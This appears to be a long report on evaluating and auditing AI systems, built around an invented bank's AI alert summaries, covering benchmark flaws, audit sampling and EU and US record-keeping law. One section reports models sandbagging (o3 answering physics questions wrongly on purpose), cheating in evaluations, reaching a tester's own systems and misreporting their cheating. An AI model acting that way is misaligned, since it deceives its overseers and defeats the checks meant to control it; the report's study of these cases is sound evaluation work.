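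In February 2026, OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. According to The Decoder, the best scores on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the estimate holds for those tasks, only about 70 percent of them were sound, so the best models must have passed some broken ones.

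The bank's 500 alerts are private, so the company that made its model has probably never seen them. But the bank's own engineers can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose they tried ten versions of the prompt on the same 500 alerts and kept the best. If every version had a true agreement rate with the experts of 95 percent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 96.5 percent on average, through luck alone. The winning version's record would be accurate, but its 480 agreements would overstate how often the system would agree with the experts on new alerts.

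### Models that recognise a test or game the score

A test is a poor guide to a model's later behaviour if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would count against it. Such reasoning is visible only when a model writes it down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have recognised tests less often or just mentioned them less, and a reader cannot tell which from a log of its output.

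A model can also earn a score in a way the test's designers did not intend. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code, within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. One test was unsolvable because of a configuration error, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to reach UK AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

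When asked, the models did not reliably report their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention cheating either. UK AISI used another language model to search the transcripts and treats the resulting counts as minimums because that model may have missed cases. Its staff also read transcripts by hand for the published results.

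Cheating can make it impossible to state a result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Research & Development World lists the three results.

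| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The rows cover the same runs and differ only in the counting rule, so a record with only one of these numbers would be seriously misleading. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers need that kind of detail to judge how independent an evaluation was.

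Gaming at the bank could be less dramatic. Suppose the software sends the writing model a list of the sentences the grader marked as unsupported and requests a new version. The easiest way to raise the score is to delete those sentences. If one of them concerned an unusual payment for which the system had failed to retrieve the record, the rewritten summary would score higher but be more dangerous. This can happen without anyone intending it when a system revises its work against a grader that penalises unsupported statements but does not penalise omissions.

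### Alerts unlike those in the test

A valid, secret and honestly passed test still applies only to cases like those in it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* shows how a test set can differ from real traffic without anyone noticing. In its varied-looking set of 5,000 texts, 65.6 percent were shorter texts placed inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether a text was an attack. On the same texts, adding the templates raised the share of attacks detected from 86.0 to 98.0 percent and lowered the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged from 21.2 to 3.2 percent. Real attackers and customers do not use the templates, so the defence would probably do worse on their texts than the headline figures suggest.

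People may also behave differently from those in the test. In τ-Bench Airline, only some of the simulated customers press the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that in 13 sound tasks where they do, customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two older models had about the same overall score, so an airline comparing only their scores would have missed the difference.

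The March alert concerned payments against invoices. Suppose 30 of the bank's 500 test alerts were of that type and five of those needed escalation, but the system escalated only one and dismissed the other 29. Four of those 29 dismissals were wrong, or 14 percent, compared with 1.7 percent of all its dismissals. With so few alerts, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 31 percent, but even 5 percent is well above 1.7 percent, so the analyst would have had good reason to read the file more closely.

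A reviewer who checks enough subgroups will always find one where the AI did badly, though, and some of these poor results will be due to chance. The bank should therefore choose the groups before it runs the evaluation, by type of alert, type of customer or size of payment. A reviewer who finds another weak group in November should treat it as a reason to run a new test on fresh alerts.

### Fields that make a weak evaluation visible

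The record filled in earlier is enough to repeat both verdicts, but a reader needs several more fields to judge them. The entries below are invented, like the bank's other details.

| Field | The bank's entry | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Dismiss everything" agrees on 480 of 500 | The total is no better than a useless rule's |
| Results by correct answer | 12 of 20 escalations caught; 468 of 480 dismissals right | The system misses 40% of the alerts that matter most |
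| Results by subgroup, with groups chosen beforehand | Invoice payments: 1 of 5 escalations caught | The March alert belongs to a group with poor results |
| Grader's error rates against human labels | Passes 95% of sound and 40% of unsound summaries; two experts labelled 500 summaries in January | A pass raises confidence from 90% to 95.5% |
| Attempts | Output check: one summary, one score. System evaluation: ten prompt versions tried on the same alerts | The pass was not one of several tries, but the 96% may be partly luck |
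| Origin and exposure of the test items | Alerts from 2025; experts labelled them without seeing the system's answers; developers could read them | The developers may have tuned the system to these alerts |
| Outputs that nobody checked | 3% of March summaries reached analysts without a score | The check does not cover every summary |

The baseline takes almost no work to compute, and breaking down the results by correct answer takes a few minutes once the bank has stored the individual answers. Measuring the grader takes much more work because experts have to read hundreds of summaries, and do so again whenever the grader or the writing model changes substantially.

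The last row matters because a rate can look good if it leaves out cases that never got a verdict. In Khatchadourian's interactive banking tests, the general language model gave a usable decision in 98.2 percent of its answers. But 259 of the 916 actions it was supposed to judge never reached it because their files were too long. It made a usable decision on 70.3 percent of all 916 actions.

Batzner and colleagues' evaluation format has fields for confidence intervals and standard errors, which the bank should also fill in. "12 of 20, interval 39 to 78 percent" is harder to misread than "60 percent". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that buyers of AI systems ask the vendor for results from each data source, next to a trivial baseline. A vendor with proper records can supply these results within a day.

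### Whether a weak evaluation makes the record useless

Storing an evaluation that proves little with hashes and witnesses may make it look better than it was, because people tend to trust what looks official. An outside timestamp on a score of 0.91 does not make the grader more accurate. Someone at the bank might therefore conclude that the careful record was a waste of effort, since it only preserves a bad test.

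But nearly every weakness described above came to light because someone had kept detailed results. The reviewer could compare the bank's system with a useless rule only because the bank had stored 500 separate answers. If it had kept only the total, nobody could have challenged or defended the 96 percent figure. The researchers who audited the prompt-injection defence had built it themselves, and the individual records led them to correct four statements in the previous version of their paper. The errors in half of the τ-Bench tasks showed up in the logs but not in the scores.

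Kirgis and colleagues answer two objections to reading logs this closely. The first is that better tests would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as agents take on longer tasks. The second is that people rely on language models to read long logs, which brings back the problem of unreliable graders. They accept that the method is imperfect but argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, and costs less than running more tests. This is reasonable, but the models that read the logs need their error rates measured too, as UK AISI did by testing its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found.

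Some weaknesses leave little trace in the record. A model that has memorised a leaked answer may produce the same text as one that worked it out, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found most of its evidence of leaks by questioning the models afterwards, and GPT-5.2's telltale reasoning was found by luck. If the bank suspects that its system was tuned to the 500 alerts, it needs a new test, because the record cannot settle the question. It has to collect alerts from after the January evaluation, have experts label them without seeing the system's answers, and run the March version on them once. The bank can do this in November only because it kept the weights, the prompt and the settings.

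## Auditing decisions from their records

Suppose the bank answers the questions about alert 55213 with a broader statement: "Every AI summary used to close an alert had passed its check." An auditor has to test it. The replay record of 4 March is not enough, because it covers only one of the alerts closed using an AI summary, and the bank may never have checked the summaries for some of the others. The statement is also too vague to test as it stands, because it gives no period and "used" and "passed" could each mean several things.

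### Rewriting the statement so that records can settle it

The auditor first turns the statement into an auditable claim by specifying its policy, its scope, the records required and who writes each one, and the decision rule. Zhao and colleagues also require that the auditor be able to obtain the records. They adapted these requirements from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Before accepting a job under that standard, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

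"Passed" is fairly easy to define because the bank's rule of 2 February sets an unrounded threshold of 0.85. The auditor only has to add which score counts if the grader scored the same text twice. "Used" is harder to define because no log can show whether an analyst ignored a summary on the screen. In March, 3 percent of summaries reached analysts without a score, and the bank says its analysts investigated those alerts from scratch. The auditor therefore counts a summary as used if the screen displayed it and the analyst closed the alert without opening a full investigation, since both conditions can be checked in the records.

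| Part of the claim | The auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Pass rule of 2 February 2026: before the analyst closes the alert, grader version 3 gives the exact text on the screen an unrounded score of at least 0.85; if it scored that text more than once, the first score counts |
| Actions and period | All alerts that analysts closed from 1 to 31 March 2026 with an AI summary on screen and no full investigation |
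| Records and writers | Closures, with a hash of the text displayed (alert-handling system, run by the IT department); scores (grader's log, kept by the model-risk team); replay records (harness, run by the AI team) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if any such closure had no passing score; supported if the records cover every closure and each had one; otherwise undecidable |
| Out of reach | Whether the analyst read the summary, and whether closing the alert was right |

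Setting these entries early stops the bank from redefining "used" when it finds awkward closures. Similarly, the European Commission's (2024) rules for auditing the largest online platforms require the audit report to describe the criteria and tests that the auditor chose before starting work, and any later changes to them.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, a claim that every action met a policy is *contradicted* if the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a score, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

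Their example is a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy is that before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway each keep a log.

For one email in March, all three logs agree, so that email met the policy. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's log has no grant. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. A third email also has no recorded grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so that email is undecidable. The gateway delivered a fourth email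 from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log does not include it. A person may have used the account, so this email is undecidable too.

Financial auditors are stricter about missing evidence. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, they should ordinarily count an item they cannot test as a deviation from the rule. *Assessing Data Reliability*, a guide from the US government's audit office (GAO), is closer to Zhao and colleagues because it has a category for data of "undetermined reliability".

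How an auditor should treat a lost record depends on the purpose of the audit. A lost record does not prove that an analyst broke a rule, so nobody should discipline the analyst over it. But if the auditor is deciding whether the output check works, the bank should not benefit from losing the evidence. The auditor can serve both purposes by reporting lost records separately and calculating the failure rate with and without them.

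### Why the bank's own log cannot support the claim

Suppose the harness's log contains two closed alerts, A and B, each with a passing score. These may have been the only closures, in which case the bank's claim is true. But an analyst may also have closed alert C on an unchecked summary, and the harness may have left it out. The log would be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the log must return the same verdict. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if C was closed and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't.

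The alert-handling system's list distinguishes the two histories because it contains C in only one of them. If C is on the list and the grader's log is complete but has no score for C, the two records contradict the claim. An entry in the harness's log showing a closure with a score of 0.79 would still be enough to contradict the claim. But to support it, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation.

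From this argument, Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim.

- *Coverage by an independent record.* A second writer's record must be able to reveal any violation. At the bank, this is the list of closures.
- *Authorisation bound to the exact action.* If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must link that approval to the details that matter, such as the recipient and the attachment. A click in the agent's own chat window is not enough. The bank's claim concerns a check, not an approval, but it needs the same kind of link: the passing score must carry the hash of the text the analyst saw.
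- *Completeness as well as integrity.* Valid hashes, signatures and checkpoints are not enough, because none of them can reveal an event that the harness left out.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If analysts could also close alerts through a back-up screen that the alert-handling system does not log, that system's list would be incomplete even though it is independent. The proof also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control, but the bank's IT department and AI team may report to the same executive. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some described coworkers adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them.

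Zhao and colleagues constructed the email case for teaching and have not tested their method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in complete records, then deleting fields or whole logs and re-signing a shortened log. The test would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly reported a violation, and how long each check took. They also leave aside sampling, auditor independence and *materiality* (how large an error has to be before it matters), all of which an auditor at the bank has to deal with.

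### Matching closures and records in both directions

The auditor starts with the closed alerts and checks them against the evaluation records. Starting from the replay records could miss alerts that nobody checked, because those alerts may have no replay record. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from the shipping documents rather than the recorded sales.

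According to the GAO, tracing from source documents to a database can reveal missing entries, and tracing from the database back to the documents can reveal entries that are wrong or do not belong there. The GAO also recommends simple tests, such as comparing record totals and looking for duplicates, missing values and dates in an impossible order. A score timestamped after the closure would fail the date test.

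Suppose the alert-handling system lists 2,000 closures that fit the auditor's definition. A program compares all of them with the grader's log.

| Closures | Result of the comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,993 | Passing score for the same text before the closure | Met the rule |
| 3 | No score, although the grader's log is complete for those days | Broke the rule |
| 1 | Score of 0.847, which the screen rounded to 0.85 | Broke the rule |
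| 1 | Passing score, but for a different text | Broke the rule, if the hashes are correct |
| 2 | No log from the grader for that hour | Undecidable |

Conversely, one replay record lists an alert as closed when the analyst had escalated it. This does not affect the claim, but the AI team should find out what caused the error.

These violations contradict the bank's claim, and even one would have been enough. They do not count against the analyst who closed alert 55213, which is among the 1,993, or show that the output check is useless. Even if both undecidable closures count as failures, the failure rate is 7 in 2,000, or 0.35 percent. The bank could truthfully have said that fewer than 1 percent of the summaries used in March lacked a pass.

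### How many records to sample

A program can match 2,000 closures in seconds, but a person needs much longer to examine the files behind each one, so the auditor draws a random sample from the 1,993 closures that met the rule. The auditor decides beforehand what counts as a fault in a record, such as a missing file, an altered text, or a grader that did not receive all the bank records behind the summary.

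If a share *p* of the records is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault rate of 5 percent and a sample of 59:

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If 5 percent or more of the records were faulty, a sample with no faults would therefore occur less than 5 percent of the time. Auditors express this by saying that the fault rate is below 5 percent "with 95 percent confidence", which does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is that low. Similarly, 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049, so if a sample of 300 records has no faults, auditors can say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent.

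*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the formula for the smallest sufficient sample:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*)

This gives 59 records for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. Roughly, *n* records without a fault put the rate below 3/*n*. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate a rate of 5 percent may accept a sample of 60 items with no deviations, but two or more deviations suggest too great a risk that the true rate is higher.

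Small samples are likely to expose widespread problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited items would fail. Ruling out rare problems takes a much larger sample. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, calculates that an auditor would need 2,995 items without an error to put the error rate below 0.1 percent.

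No practical sample can support a claim about "every" summary. If an auditor checks 59 of the 1,993 records and finds them all sound, as many as 97 of the closures could still have faulty records, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 sound records, as many as 18 could. These figures take into account that the list is finite, a case for which the standards body ASTM (2009) has published a method. To be 95 percent confident that no record is faulty, the auditor would have to examine 1,894 of them. A sample is therefore much more useful for testing a claim with a stated tolerance, such as "fewer than 1 percent of the records are faulty".

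The auditor must also fix the sample size beforehand. An auditor who planned from the start to examine 93 records could accept one faulty record and still put the fault rate below 5 percent. But suppose the auditor draws 59, finds one fault, and only then draws another 34, hoping they will all be sound. If exactly 5 percent of the records are faulty, an auditor who works this way has a 7.5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is lower, instead of at most a 5 percent chance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that anyone who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a method designed for that purpose.

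The 5 percent limit also depends on the auditor recognising every fault. If a tired reader notices only half of them, 59 apparently sound records put the true rate below about 10 percent instead. The records must also come from the whole of March, because 59 records from one quiet afternoon are weak evidence about the rest of the month.

The European Commission's rules for platform audits require auditors to choose the sample without interference from the company and to justify its size and method in the report. At the bank, the auditor should obtain the full list and its checkpoints before revealing which records are in the sample, so that nobody can repair those records first. The auditor should also examine alert 55213 separately, because a random sample of 59 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. When calculating the rate, the auditor must leave out any records picked for a special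 reason.

### Checking the sampled records

For each record in the sample, the auditor verifies the hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints. The auditor also has to check whether the record covers everything it appears to cover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a service that recorded hashes of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. The service stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and for 74 addresses it had stored exactly that amount. The hashes for those 74 addresses were correct, but they may have covered only the beginning of the content.

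Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The bank needs this information too. If the grader's software cuts off long inputs, the grader might pass a summary after reading only the first 20 of 23 bank records, and every hash would still match.

Next, the auditor re-scores each summary a set number of times with the March version of the grader. A new score below 0.85 does not contradict the bank's claim that the summary *had* passed, so the auditor reports it as a separate finding. But if the grader's log contains a score of 0.91 and ten new scores are all around 0.60, the auditor probably has the wrong text, the wrong grader or a false log, and has to find out which.

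The auditor then inspects all the mismatches, including those from the reconciliation. For the closure whose text didn't match, the software might have added a blank line after the check, or it might have dropped a sentence about an overseas payment. Either change breaks a rule requiring exact text, but only the second could have misled the analyst. The PCAOB also asks auditors to consider the cause of each deviation, such as carelessness, a misunderstanding or a deliberate act. If three summaries went unscored during a single grader failure, the bank would need to repair the software. If one analyst regularly closed alerts without waiting for a score, the bank would have to deal with that analyst.

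Finally, the auditor reports the result and the gaps. For the bank, the main finding might read:

> The records for March 2026 contradict the claim. Of 2,000 closures, five had no passing score for the text displayed. Two more cannot be decided because the grader's log for one hour is missing. A random sample of 300 of the other 1,993 closures contained no faulty records, so the share of faulty records among those 1,993 is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

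Zhao and colleagues would also have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. The report should recommend repairs too. The obvious repair here is to change the alert-handling system so that an alert can't be closed unless the displayed text has a passing score or the analyst has opened a full investigation.

### Who should carry out the audit

The model-risk team knows the grader best but should not audit it, because it runs the check and keeps one of the logs. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, allows a bank's internal audit department or an outside firm to test its controls against money laundering. A bank with neither may use qualified staff who are not involved in the work they test. The testers should report directly to the board, or to a board committee made up mostly or entirely of outside directors.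 Under the FFIEC's examination procedures, examiners also consider whether the tests cover how the bank manages alerts.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and found that most had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor should be.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An internal team that uses an AI agent from the same model family as the audited agent gets 0 overall, because the two agents are likely to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that such an audit would report only 5.9 percent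 of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure comes from values they assumed, not from real audits.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If reviewers' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reviewers are worth fewer than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The bank's auditor must re-score with the original grader, because the aim is to reproduce its verdict. To check whether the summaries omit important payments, the auditor should use a person or a very different model. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person, not an AI system, to sign the audit opinion.

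Money can compromise an auditor as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between the industry and auditing. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also urges research into ways to make auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. Of the four levels of assurance it defines, only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by a company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

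An independent auditor still needs access to the data and systems being audited. The European Commission requires large platforms to give their auditors all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to computer systems, staff and premises. At the bank, the auditor should be able to query the alert-handling system directly, because an export prepared by the AI team could leave out the closures the auditor is looking for.

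Legal rights of access have not ensured good audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round of these platform audits. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the platform tells minors from adults, and reached a positive conclusion without giving any accuracy figures. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not get enough evidence about changes to the platform's recommendations over the whole period, and reached a negative conclusion. The study covered only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential ones may contain the missing figures. But if admitting a lack of evidence leads to a worse result than not mentioning it, companies have a reason to prefer auditors who don't mention it. A regulator who treats "undecidable" more harshly than an unexplained "supported" would give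 banks the same incentive.

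## Meeting legal record-keeping duties

An auditor can test only the records that still exist at the time of the audit. The law sets minimum retention periods for some records, but these are often short, and the records it covers are rarely enough for a replay. In the European Union, the main record-keeping duties specific to AI come from the AI Act of 2024, and most of them do not apply yet.

### When the EU duties begin

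The duties concern *high-risk* AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates (Annex I of the Act). Others serve listed purposes such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the articles on logging, human oversight and document keeping, but does not change what they require.

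Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore start using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never have to keep logs under the Act, as long as the system's design never changed significantly.

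Few systems built on language models stay the same for that long. The bank in the example adopted a new prompt in June 2026 and will probably replace the model at some point. Article 111(2) does not say whether either would count as a significant change. A company that relies on the exemption should keep every dated version, with test results from before and after each change, because it may have to show that the design is still essentially the same.

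The bank's alert system is probably outside these rules. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud and does not list monitoring transactions for money laundering. The duties would matter to the bank if it used a similar system to recommend whether to grant personal loans.

### Who must keep what

The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own loan system is both. A bank also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk one, such as scoring loan applicants.

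The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of the main record-keeping provisions.

| Article | Who | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, declaration of conformity, and any decisions by outside certification bodies | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
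| 19 | Provider | Logs that the system generates automatically, if the provider controls them | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | The same logs, if the deployer controls them | The same |

Six months is a minimum, and logs for a purpose such as long-term lending may need to be kept much longer. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can also set a different period. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, so a bank has to check that law as well.

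The Act requires records of the system evaluation to be kept longer than records of the output check. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include test logs and signed, dated test reports, which the provider keeps for ten years. But the log of what the system wrote about one applicant may be deleted after six months. A bank that kept records only for the minimum periods could prove in 2035 that its loan system had agreed with experts on 480 of 500 test cases, but not what the system had recommended for anyone who applied in 2028.

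The ten years also start when the system goes into service, not when it contributes to a decision. If a system enters service in January 2028, the provider may discard the test reports in January 2038, even if a decision made a month earlier relied on them.

A bank that rents its model also depends on the supplier. Under the amended Article 25(4), the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not require replay, so the bank should negotiate terms that make replay possible, such as notice before the supplier changes the model and continued access to the old version.

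### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 describes the logs that providers and deployers must keep. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

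The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from camera images. The logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list is too short for a replay, because it omits the model version, the threshold for a match, and input data that produced no match. If the system failed to recognise a wanted person, the required entries would show when it was used and which database it searched, but nobody could use them to test the image again.

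For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A log with the time, the recommendation and any error for each loan application might serve the three purposes. For instance, it could show that refusals had doubled in March. But nobody could use it to re-score a summary, because it would contain neither the summary nor its source documents. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

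| Part of the bank's replay record | Does the Act expressly require it for a high-risk system? |
|---|---|
| Test logs and reports from the system evaluation | Yes, in the technical documentation |
| Time of each use | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Full input | Only for remote biometric identification, and only if it led to a match |
| Text of each output, grader's score and pass rule | No |
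| Name of the person who reviewed the output | Only for remote biometric identification |
| What that person saw, did and gave as a reason | No |
| Outside checkpoints or a second writer | No |

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by a software developer, reads the article more ambitiously. It argues that people need these records most when they distrust the operator, perhaps in a dispute eighteen months later, and that the Act therefore in effect requires records that a stranger can check. This is a good aim for an engineer, but Article 12 does not mention outside verification, and the developer is promoting a tool that provides it. Under Article 21, an authority can demand access to a provider's logs, but it will receive only what the provider chose to record and still has.

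The Act comes closest to protecting a replay after a *serious incident*. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the system for only a short time. The EU's AI Office can also order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents, but such an order cannot restore logs they have already deleted.

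### Oversight and explanations

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The article does not require anyone to record whether overseers did these things in a particular case. Even if a provider's manual explains automation bias, an analyst could still approve every output within two seconds.

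The deployer has to choose the people who oversee the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page says they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. In practice, only the deployer can show how its staff used the provider's screen, although the provider can show what the screen allowed them to do.

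*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies expect an organisational chart to be enough proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and defining what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention and where a problem goes next. It also recommends keeping a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A bank that already stores the analyst's authority, screen, actions and reason has most of this evidence, but would still need to write down what should trigger an intervention.

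According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone the bank refused a loan could use this right, unless another EU law already gave them the same one.

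To answer such a request honestly, the bank would have to know whether the loan officer read the AI summary and what else the officer considered. The replay record includes this information in the part that covers the decision-maker. But Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to see the log, learn the grader's score or have anyone repeat the check, so a bank could give a clear explanation that nobody outside the bank could verify.

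It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* still gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date, and the postponement does not name the chapter that contains Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) may also exclude older systems whose design has not changed. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a lender would be unwise to assume it can ignore requests under Article 86.

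### Standards still in progress

Two technical standards are meant to supply some of the detail missing from Article 12. According to its summary, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

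*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for formal comment. CEN-CENELEC's entry for the European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. Companies would then have about six months before the Annex III rules apply, or less if publication is delayed further.

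Once published, the standard would gain its full legal effect only if the EU also cited it in its Official Journal. Companies that followed it would then be presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. This would make compliance easier to show, but a standard for logging events might not require everything a replay needs. A company designing its records now should build them around the questions it expects to be asked, then map the fields to the standard once the final text is out.

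The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting its own voluntary guidance. Zhao and colleagues examined two drafts that were open to the public in September 2026. AI 300-1 covers documentation only for datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. A bank that followed it could document its model thoroughly and still have no record of the prompt, the lookup tools or the harness. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for what people want to know.

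Yue Zhao, the lead author, sent NIST two comments that month. In the first, Zhao proposed documenting an agent's tool definitions together with the version of the model that uses them. In the second, Zhao proposed identifying the evaluated object in every evaluation record.

### Two American rules

In the United States, record-keeping duties depend on what the AI is used for. Banks must keep the records required by the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main law against money laundering, for five years. A bank that reports suspicious activity must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years from filing. If an analyst dismisses an alert, the bank files no such report. In October 2025, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and the banking regulators said in an FAQ that the Act does not require banks to document a decision not to file.

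The bank could therefore have good records of the customers it reported and almost none of those it cleared. This suits a rule meant to help investigators, but the person reviewing alert 55213 is asking about a dismissal. An examiner checking whether the bank's monitoring works would also need to look at dismissed alerts, because they would include any suspicious payments the AI system missed.

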